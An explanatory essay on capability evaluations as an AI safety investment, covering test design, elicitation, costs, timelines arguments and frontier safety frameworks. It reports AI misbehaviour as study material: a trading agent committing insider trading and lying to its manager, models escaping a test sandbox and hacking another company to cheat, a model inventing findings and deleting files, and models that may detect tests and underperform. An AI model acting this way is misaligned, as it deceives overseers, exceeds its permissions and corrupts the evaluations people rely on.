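# Capability evaluations as a quick-payoff investment in AI safety

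## What is a capability evaluation, and what counts as a payoff?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do when testers push it to do its best. In AI safety, these evaluations mostly cover abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers test their own models this way, and so do third-party evaluators, which can be any outside non-profit, company, university group or government office. The government offices include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Testing before a model reaches customers or the public is called pre-deployment testing.

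Many people in AI safety think capability evaluations have the quickest payoff of any work in the field, because developers, legislatures and governments adopted them within a few years. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a payoff, since a law can require a test and a developer can run it without reducing the risk.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluations into those that test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and those that test whether it has the propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. The paper calls the second type alignment evaluations, but they are now more commonly called propensity evaluations. Safeguard tests, by contrast, probe the protections around a model, such as refusals, filters and limits on access.

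Suppose an AI office assistant assigns staff to jobs. A capability evaluation gives it a list of people, skills and tasks and checks whether it can find the most productive allocation. A propensity evaluation checks whether it habitually gives the responsible jobs to men, even though it can find the better allocation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also uses staff assignment as an example of a capable system failing through bias. In a safeguard test, a tester poses as a nosy manager, asks the assistant for a colleague's medical notes, and keeps rewording the request to see whether it stays blocked.

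The AI Safety Institute (2024) published early examples of capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations. For capability, its researchers asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. For propensity, it presented a test by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which a model acted as a trading agent for a fictional company. Apollo told the model that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure and gave it an insider tip. The agent bought the stock 70% of the time and often gave its manager a false account afterwards. The institute warned that a single staged example is little evidence of how often this would happen in real use. For safeguards, it worked with the company Faculty AI and found that basic prompting tricks broke a model's protections immediately.

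Capability and propensity also differ as quantities. In standard test theory, a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the odds turn. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model a propensity by multiplying two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, so that success peaks in a band between them. Suppose a model has a slight liking for red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the liking costs it the right answer; if the blue pot holds $200, it does no damage. This is why testers can sensibly push for the maximum when they measure a capability. With a tendency there is no maximum worth pushing for, and what they need to know is where the model sits in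 ordinary use.

One event can involve both capability and propensity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Exploiting a previously unknown software flaw took capability, while leaving the test environment to do it was a matter of propensity. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, opens with this incident but treats capability and propensity separately, because an obedient model can help a malicious user and a disobedient one can be too weak to do harm.

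### The five steps

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workflow for testing an existing model in four steps, or five if we separate the comparison with a threshold from the action that follows. A cyber test illustrates these steps, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through one in detail.

1. Name a route to harm. Goemans and colleagues specify an attacker, a means of attack and a target. In their example a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. They start with the easiest routes, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere.

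2. Design proxy tasks. Nobody can let a model loose on a real power grid, so testers build stand-ins. The common choice in cyber is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system and a program checks the answer. Testers also owe some evidence, from experts or from trials with people, that success at these exercises tracks skill in the real thing.

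3. Elicit the model's best performance. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's full ability during a test. AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods: better prompts, different sampling settings, extra training in the domain, breaking the model's safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in several rounds. Testers tune on one set of tasks and score on another, because otherwise they would overestimate the model.

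4. Compare the result with a threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger protections. To be usable it needs a number, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind maps its thresholds to measurable scores. In the cyber example the number is the apprentice's own result on the same exercises.

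5. Trigger an action. The developer might hold back the release, add filters, restrict access to vetted users or tighten security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy. Shevlane and colleagues would also have it delay or pause training. Developers usually set out such commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties capability thresholds to protections and that each company calls by its own name.

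The effect of elicitation on test results is easy to underrate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it), and a test records only performance. The gap can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, cites work by the non-profit evaluator METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version did. A careless test of a new model can therefore give a lower score than a careful test of an old one.

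If the model stays below the threshold, the action in step five is usually to carry on. This means inferring from the model's failure on the evaluation that it is safe, and that inference has its own weak points.

### Formats and their price

The cheapest format is the question set. Testers put hundreds of multiple-choice or open-ended questions to a model, and a second model grades the open answers against an expert-written rubric. AISI says it can complete light, automated testing within a few days, or within one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. Most of the money goes on computing and on the experts who write the questions and calibrate the grader beforehand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and blocs that includes the UK and the US. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*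 (2026), advises evaluators to balance the number of questions and repeat runs against their budget. It also warns that automation leads testers towards measuring what a machine can score, which may differ from what they wanted to know.

Agent tasks, such as the capture-the-flag exercises, come next. The model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps. AISI counts these as automated tests too, because a program can often score the outcome. But someone has to build the target systems and adapt the scaffolding to each model, and each attempt uses far more computing than answering a single question. AISI allots one to two weeks to its middle tier of testing, which adds manual elicitation and some probing by human experts.

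Human uplift trials are at the slow, expensive end of capability evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a design in which one group of participants gets the model, a control group does not, and researchers compare their performance. AISI estimates that its most intensive tier of evaluation, which can include such trials, takes several weeks, and it considers the trials impractical to run for every capability of concern. Expenses include recruitment, supervision, participants' time and, in biology, a laboratory.

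Such trials are expensive largely because they need many participants. Suppose that 5% of people can finish a laboratory procedure unaided and that a model doubles this to 10%. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The CSIS explainer mentions a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect from mid-2025 models on completing a multistage task. A trial of that size could miss a doubling from a low base. It would be less likely to miss an effect as large as the one in another study the explainer cites, where non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. If 10% succeeded with only the internet, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about one in three succeeded with a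 model. Writing a protocol is also much easier than carrying it out, so the two results do not contradict each other.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after test runs with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour. That may be good science, but it leaves step four without a clear number to compare with a threshold.

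In practice, evaluators start with the least demanding tests and run harder ones only if needed. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the sequence for biology. A developer first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. If the new model scores higher, testers check specific bottlenecks, such as whether it can guide a novice through practical laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of the threat, with and without the model. AISI uses similar tiers and says it is an open question how far lower-tier results can substitute for higher-tier ones. If an early test gives a false negative, evaluators don't run the later ones.

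### From a test to less harm

An evaluation does not change the abilities or tendencies of the model that customers get, so any reduction in risk has to come from what somebody does afterwards. Extra training for elicitation may produce a modified copy, but it leaves the customers' version unchanged. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that evaluations alone could not deliver its mission, that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Shevlane and colleagues likewise called evaluation "necessary but *not sufficient*".

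The route from research to safety has five links. The table follows the cyber test along it, as an imagined case.

| Link | In the cyber case | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A test exists | Researchers publish a set of exercises with an apprentice's score for comparison | The exercises |
| Someone adopts it | A developer writes the test into its release policy | A dated policy, law or agreement |
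| The test yields a finding | A new model beats the apprentice | A test report |
| A decision changes | The developer delays release and restricts access | Signs that it had planned otherwise |
| Harm does not occur | An attacker who would have used the model against a water company cannot | A comparison with events that never happened |

Uptake here means that a developer, a legislature or a government body has adopted an evaluation or used its results. The lag of a line of research is the time from its start to its use in practice. People who say that evaluations pay off quickly usually mean that the lag before uptake was short. Reduced risk is a different kind of payoff that comes only as the last step, and a short lag is not evidence that anyone has reached it.

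Uptake is easier to count than averted harm because it leaves a record, such as a dated policy. Even a changed decision is hard to establish from outside, since a company that delays a model after a worrying result may have had commercial reasons to delay it anyway. Uptake still matters, because a test that nobody runs cannot change a decision. But an adopted test may not produce a finding, a finding may not change a decision, and the new protection may not work. If, for illustration, each of these steps followed the previous one half the time, one adoption in eight would lead to less harm.

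Some benefits skip part of the chain. Developers may take more care when they expect an outside test, and AISI cites this kind of incentive as one reason for independent evaluation. A striking demonstration may also influence a legislator who never reads a test report. These effects could be large, but they too reduce risk only if someone behaves differently as a result.

Reassuring results are hard to classify as payoffs. According to Shah and colleagues, developers would typically use capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the ability to enable misuse and so needs no mitigations. If the argument is right, the evaluation usefully spares developers needless protections but does not make the model safer. If the argument is wrong, the evaluation does harm by increasing confidence in a bad release.

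Shah and colleagues also distinguish capability evaluations, which show whether protections are necessary, from attempts to break those protections, which show whether they suffice. The protections come from risk-reducing work, which makes harm less likely or less severe. This work covers safeguards, security and alignment research, which tries to give models the right tendencies. Evaluation and risk-reducing work draw on some of the same talent, money and political attention. Evaluation crowds out risk-reducing work if it attracts so much of these that risk-reducing work gets less than it otherwise would. A quick payoff in uptake could then come with a smaller reduction in risk.

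## Why is evaluation work expected to pay off sooner than alignment research?

The case for evaluations as a fast route to safety dates mostly from 2023, and evaluators wrote much of it. One of them was Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which was then called ARC Evals and was part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

The team first asked how a catastrophic AI system would come to exist. Someone has to decide to build or release it, and few people would do so intending a disaster. More likely, the developer wrongly believes the system is safe, or knows it is risky and goes ahead because a rival seems about to do something dangerous anyway.

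A good test would help with both problems. A developer that can measure the danger is less likely to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. If rivals also agree in advance how they will respond when a model reaches a given threshold, each has less reason to fear that the others will continue anyway. Such an agreement should be easiest to get early, because a developer that thinks the danger is far off gives up little by promising to stop if it appears. The team hoped for a fairly modest gain, perhaps an extra year at a point when models were capable enough to help with alignment research.

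The first threshold was whether a model could copy itself to new servers, obtain money and avoid being shut down. In one task, an OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-003, had to improve the software that gave it its tools. It broke the job into sensible steps, searched the code, found nothing, and then wrote a summary of made-up findings. It also tended to delete the files on its own server. These failures were enough to conclude, without a theory of alignment, that the model would not be able to keep itself running on the open internet.

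Later that year, Shevlane and colleagues argued more broadly that test results should inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether to release it, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to guard it. They also pointed out that regulators of food, drugs, cars and airliners already rely on tools for assessing new products. Evaluations would therefore fit into a kind of regulation that governments know how to run.

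Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) makes the most ambitious claim, that good evaluations would let researchers solve alignment by trial and error, as they do most engineering problems. A developer could catch a misaligned model during training, change the method and try again. Without good evaluations, it might release the model without realising it was misaligned, so the first attempt at alignment would have to succeed. If that is right, evaluation speeds up alignment research, and the two don't have to compete.

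Apollo listed eight assumptions behind its case, and the first two concern regulation. One is that regulations will demand external, independent audits, because developers who choose their own auditors will drift towards cheap and lenient ones. The other is that regulations will demand action after a worrying result. Without such action, Apollo wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits". It also assumed that:

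- researchers can solve alignment by working with present-day kinds of AI;
- audits stay affordable;
- a model cannot escape before anyone audits it;
- only a few organisations can build the most powerful models;
- interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, makes progress;
- developers do not train their models to pass the audits.

The list is long for a strategy considered straightforward, and evaluators control only some of the items.

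A scenario that circulated in the AI safety community in 2023 was an attempt to quantify the difficulties. In the story, leading developers sign a joint evaluation agreement in 2024, and governments start to back it in 2025. In 2027, a test reveals that a model halfway through training is planning to deceive its makers and eventually overpower humanity. The developer pauses, and researchers from several organisations use the time gained to work out together how to align the model.

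The writer then guessed at the odds of each way this could fail, given that the earlier steps had worked:

- 25% that nobody develops useful tests;
- 10% that developers do not adopt them;
- 10% that a weaker standard wins out;
- 18% that developers learn to pass the tests without fixing the underlying problem;
- 2% that the tests speed up dangerous research;
- 20% that a developer gets the warning and presses on.

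Multiplying these figures gives about a 39% chance of success. The writer called them wild guesses, and they should be treated as such. The plot is more useful than the numbers because, in it, a propensity evaluation averts the catastrophe by combining interpretability with techniques that nobody had discovered in 2023. By then, the capability evaluations, which were quicker to build, have lost priority.

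### Where the speed comes from

Evaluators can work on models that already exist, so they can run a test this week, find its flaws and run a better one next week. A researcher who worries about AI systems that could outwit their overseers may have no such system to study, and must use substitutes. But much other safety work, including filters and monitoring, also uses today's models, so this is a reason to prefer practical work in general. Results on today's models may also not hold for later ones. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to forecast a large model's abilities by testing smaller ones, but acknowledged that some abilities emerge only at greater scale.

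Testing also doesn't change the training process. An alignment method usually has to be used during training, so a developer has to trust it with a very expensive model and may end up with a slower or less capable product. An evaluator needs access to the model, computing time and staff. Barnes's team thought a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could reasonably spend a few percent of that on evaluating the model.

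Testing a model only after training finishes may be too late. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Barnes said that by then a thief could already steal the model, and the developer would find it hard not to use something that had cost so much. She would rather have developers test their existing models before a big training run and ask which protections will be ready in time. She even suggested that pre-deployment testing could do harm, because if it delays release, outsiders may not find out how capable a company's internal models have become until the company is building the next one. Her alternative makes more sense as safety policy, but it is less convenient because it could mean cancelling or shrinking a training run, which is about the largest change to training that anyone could ask for.

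Capability evaluations don't require a solution to alignment, because a model too weak to do serious harm is safe whatever its intentions. When Barnes's team tried to get early models to do dangerous things, the models failed because they lacked the ability, not because they refused. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, she said that capability evaluations did the most to support the belief that current models were safe. She thought the case for future models might rest instead on alignment evaluations or on tests of control measures, which are designed to work even if the model is hostile.

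This advantage ends once a model can do serious damage, because a developer then has to argue that it won't, or that nobody can make it do so. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest kind to build, because good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has a real chance to gain power. Even a capability test can depend on the model's cooperation. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that a model with hidden reasoning might recognise a dangerous-capability test and deliberately underperform. She did not think this likely for the models of the time, but the test would give a weak model the same score as a strong one that was hiding its ability.

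More recent evidence makes that worry harder to dismiss. In the METR research note *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. The researchers found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. This doesn't show that the models then behave differently, but it means that a model with something to hide could know when to hide it. Ruling that out is part of the alignment problem that evaluators had hoped to leave for later.

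Evaluation results can also be easier for policymakers to understand. A minister can understand a video of an AI system breaking into a computer, but few ministers will read a paper on training methods. Shevlane and colleagues asked for some evaluations that need little technical knowledge to follow, and for demonstrations to policymakers, the public and company leaders. This seems a real advantage, at least for bad news, because a model that builds a working exploit in front of a committee has shown that it can do so.

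A reassuring result is much harder to communicate honestly than an alarming one. Apollo wrote that behavioural tests can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent. A pass therefore relies on assumptions about which threats the testers considered, how well the tasks represented those threats, and how hard the testers pushed the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers often cannot justify these assumptions well. A non-specialist who sees only the pass would struggle to notice this, and false confidence is the first danger on Apollo's list.

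Finally, evaluators already had likely users for their work. Some of them helped to write the case for evaluations, since Shevlane and colleagues included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. Barnes's team expected that a government that wanted to regulate would gladly adopt a good standard if a few friendly developers had already signed up to it, because this would save the government work. Most alignment researchers had nothing comparable to offer because their methods were unfinished.

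However, developers who want evaluations may not want bad results. Apollo worried that developers might use audits to deflect criticism, or do less safety work of their own because they expected auditors to catch problems. Auditors also have a reason to keep each leading developer happy, since there are only a handful to work for. Apollo compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and proposed that regulators choose the auditors. That requires legislation, which takes longer than signing a contract with a willing company.

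### What short timelines add

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of when AI systems will be able to do the work of top human researchers, or reach some similar level. Shorter timelines make research that needs a decade less useful.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company with no loss of ability. He imagined such a company promising to carry out any safety plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed the company by no more than three months. He assumed that alignment research would produce no major breakthroughs before then and that governance would not change much. At a minimum, he wanted the company to secure its model weights and ensure that the first AI to substantially speed up alignment research was not successfully scheming, meaning covertly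 working towards goals of its own.

Evaluations are in the plan's top layer, and Hobbhahn wanted significantly more resources for them. They are used partly to check other protections, and he guessed that building tests for a monitoring or control method takes at least as much work as inventing the method. He also wanted more capability evaluations in areas such as AI research, cyber attacks and persuasion, and better ways to tell how close testers had come to a model's full ability. He asked for forecasts of when a model would start to succeed at tasks that all current models fail, and for demonstrations aimed at people who would not read the papers. He wrote that most effort so far had gone into capability, and that it was time to shift significantly more towards propensity.

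He asked at least as much of everyone else:

- Developers should keep models whose written reasoning people can read and which accurately reflects why the model acts, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary use and raises it up to fivefold in high-stakes work.
- Every company should have a full team building monitors that watch for scheming and power-seeking.
- Control research should grow perhaps a hundredfold and move onto the most advanced systems.
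- Researchers should learn how scheming develops, for instance by searching 100 million real model responses for signs of it.
- Companies should protect their weights and algorithmic secrets, and stop employees from running large, unmonitored training jobs.

Hobbhahn put improved alignment training and longer-term work such as interpretability in a second layer of priorities. He still wanted them, but thought it too risky to rely on working out the fundamentals first.

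Hobbhahn's plan supports evaluations without singling them out. Monitoring should pay off just as quickly, and he called it cheap and neglected. One commenter thought readable reasoning and monitoring would very likely be enough to keep the first such AI from scheming successfully. If so, an extra engineer might do more good building a monitor than another capability test. Much of Hobbhahn's plan is other people's work, which is more notable because he works for an evaluation organisation.

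The plan also fits awkwardly with Apollo's earlier assumptions. Apollo had written that audits need regulations that force developers to act on the results. Hobbhahn allowed that governments might make some voluntary commitments and outside audits compulsory by 2027, but he expected no larger legislation in the US or UK. Short timelines make a fast test more attractive, but they also leave legislators less time to require developers to act on its results. Another commenter found it plausible that governments would not react in time, but sketched an alternative plan for involving them that included demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Evaluations would matter in such a plan mainly because they might change what governments are willing to do.

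### An illustration with numbers

How much does a head start matter? The following figures are invented to show how the argument works, and are not forecasts.

Suppose that evaluations take 1 year to become usable and an alignment agenda takes 6, and that the world needs safety results within 2 years (30% probability), 5 years (30%) or 12 years (40%). Evaluations would arrive in time in every case, but the agenda would arrive in time only in the 12-year case. For the two to have equal expected value, a finished agenda would have to be worth 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as much as the evaluations. If the probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, it would have to be worth 10 times as much.

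Arriving in time is no use if nobody acts on the result, so each side also needs a chance of being acted on:

break-even ratio = (chance evaluations are in time × chance someone acts on them) ÷ (chance the agenda is in time × chance someone acts on it)

| Chance of being acted on | Odds of 30/30/40 | Odds of 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 for evaluations, 1 for the agenda | 0.5 | 2 |
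| 0.2 for both | 2.5 | 10 |

In the middle row, under the longer timelines, the alignment agenda comes out ahead even if it is worth only a little more than half as much as the evaluations. Such a gap in uptake is conceivable, because acting on a worrying test result requires a company to give something up, while the company would want an alignment method that made its models more reliable anyway. But companies might also leave a method unused if it made models slower or less capable, in which case the bottom row applies and the evaluations' head start counts in full. The comparison therefore depends on how likely someone is to act on an evaluation finding relative to an alignment method, rather than on the absolute likelihood.

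The table also assumes that chance is the same in all three cases. If companies are racing and laws are weak when time is short, nobody may act on evaluations in the 2-year and 5-year cases. Then both kinds of work count only in the 12-year case, and the break-even ratio is 1 under either set of odds. The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues more generally that if nothing available can reduce the risk soon, researchers should work on bigger projects even if they probably won't have time to finish them.

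An unfinished alignment agenda may still be worth something. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that AIs could take over incomplete agendas, and that without these agendas people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. If an unfinished agenda keeps a quarter of its value when it would otherwise arrive too late, then with equal chances of being acted on, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.8, and from 10 to about 3.1. The correction is largest under short timelines, where evaluations' head start had looked most decisive. It depends on the AI being trustworthy enough to do the work, which is one of the things the agenda was meant to secure. The example also favours evaluations by assuming that a test built in the first year still works in the twelfth.

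Success may also be worth more in some cases than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note whose authors call it rough, recommends weighting each timeline by both its probability and how much good an effort could do in it. It estimates that avoiding an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave power in a few hands. If results in the 12-year case count for 1.4 times as much as in the others, the ratios of 2.5 and 10 fall to about 2.1 and 7.4, a fairly small change.

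Forethought also thinks that people who can do useful work immediately may be able to reduce the risk more if time is short, which is a reason for them to plan for short timelines. For funders, it leans towards longer timelines, because large sums are hard to spend well in two years. An experienced engineer choosing a job and a foundation planning a decade of grants could therefore agree on all the odds and still sensibly choose differently, with the engineer building tests and the foundation funding alignment research.

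## How quickly did AI developers build evaluations into their own policies?

Anthropic was the first developer to build evaluations into its own policies, less than two years after the first tests. ARC Evals (now METR) began testing models in 2022 and had tested GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea for such policies also came from ARC Evals.

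OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

| Step | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
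| ARC Evals starts testing models | 2022 | |
| Anthropic's framework | September 2023 | 9 to 20 months after the first tests |
| OpenAI's framework | December 2023 | 3 months after Anthropic's |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | 5 months after OpenAI's |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Less than a month after Google DeepMind's |
| Twelve published frameworks | By December 2025 | At most 19 months after Seoul |

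Companies moved quickly partly because they could publish a framework before solving the technical problems in it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced a later rewrite, Anthropic recalls that it defined its early levels of protection in detail and intentionally left the higher ones largely undefined. It hoped to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. As Barnes's team had expected, companies were most willing to make promises while the danger seemed far off.

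Anthropic also believes that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. The timing fits, but governments were pressing companies for commitments in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's policy influenced them.

Uptake was also incomplete. The 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) lists six companies that signed at Seoul but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed nor published a framework.

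### How a framework works

A framework turns the steps of an evaluation into a standing rule, which starts with a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is similar, but the model has to give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines matter because a developer that compared each model only with the one before it could approve a series of small increases that added up to a large one.

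The tests have to be frequent enough to catch a model before it becomes dangerous and thorough enough to show what it can do. Anthropic at first gave itself three months between rounds. In a review of its policy's first year, the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, out of some tests (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing elicitation. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also gave models more time to improve between them.

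Since a model can improve between tests, a framework also needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer, which meant roughly that tests should detect warning signs when a model has only a sixth of the effective computing power (training computation, adjusted for better methods) at which it would become dangerous. The company later acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict that point. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need proper predictions in future.

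When a model crosses a threshold, the developer's policy mainly requires security for the model's weights and deployment measures against misuse by customers. OpenAI requires both for a model at its High threshold, with the deployment measures in place before release. At its Critical threshold, which covers qualitatively new threats, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Most frameworks add conditions for halting release or development if the protections are not ready.

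Finally, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind the thresholds, and a board committee can examine management's decisions, which the board can reverse. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, reports on capabilities and safeguards went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so it is hard for outsiders to tell who could stop a release.

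METR counted how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine common elements:

| Element | Policies |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
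| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

The elements that depend most on capability evaluations are among the less common. All twelve companies promise some protections, but only nine define the thresholds that would trigger them, and only seven plan to test in a way that avoids underestimating the model's capabilities. By METR's count, six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Counting the twelve published frameworks therefore overstates how widely developers had adopted capability evaluations.

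### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In October 2024, when its models were still at ASL-2, it published a non-binding plan for ASL-3. The plan had four layers of defence against misuse:

- Access controls would suit the protections to the customer, with looser ones only for vetted partners.
- Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous material, would check requests and answers in real time.
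- Slower monitoring would follow, with a cheap model scanning conversations and passing anything suspicious to a more capable one.
- A rapid-response process would find and patch new jailbreaks, the tricks that users find to get around a model's safeguards.

To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's authorisation for access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

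In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 protections for it. The company did so as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

Anthropic has since described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models now pass most of the tests of biological knowledge that it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, since a model may pass without being able to guide a novice through the practical work. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, developers have more powerful models, so even a clear result would apply to an older model.

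Anthropic went ahead with the protections despite this uncertainty because it did not require proof that Opus 4 was dangerous. If it had, the same results would not have triggered them. Developers who set a threshold therefore also have to decide what to do when tests are inconclusive, and that choice can matter as much as the threshold.

There is reasonable evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and its plan from seven months earlier supports this. Some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. It is unknown whether the protections have stopped an attack. They were in place 20 months after the first version of the policy, which took much less time to write.

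Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet in the month it took effect. An amendment of 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but the exception is notable because the company's own staff can reach the weights.

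### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (practice not mentioned) to 100% (covered as well as possible). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%.

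These scores are very low, but the researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and aviation has had decades to develop its practices. Their comparison between companies is fairer. They combined the best score any company earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. The median score is a third of that, although every practice in the hypothetical framework already appears in some company's document.

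Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to the leading developers. Companies outside the leading five earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and the study suggests that these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The gap between the median and the imaginary framework varied by subject. For governance, which covers audits, risk officers and board oversight, the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could already copy much of this from banking or nuclear power. For risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and measuring models against them, the figures were 39% and 17%. Even the best existing practice in this area is weak, possibly because nobody has developed good methods yet. Capability evaluations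 belong mostly to risk analysis, so companies adopted them before the methods were mature.

In the detailed findings, nine companies scored zero on commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk. An evaluation starts from an identified route to harm, so developers don't test for dangers that nobody has identified. No company reached 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. If a policy uses a word such as "severe", the developer can wait until it has seen the results to decide whether they count as severe.

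The study scores what companies wrote, so it could overrate a company that ignores a detailed document or underrate a careful one whose document is vague. What companies do may differ from what they wrote. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them.

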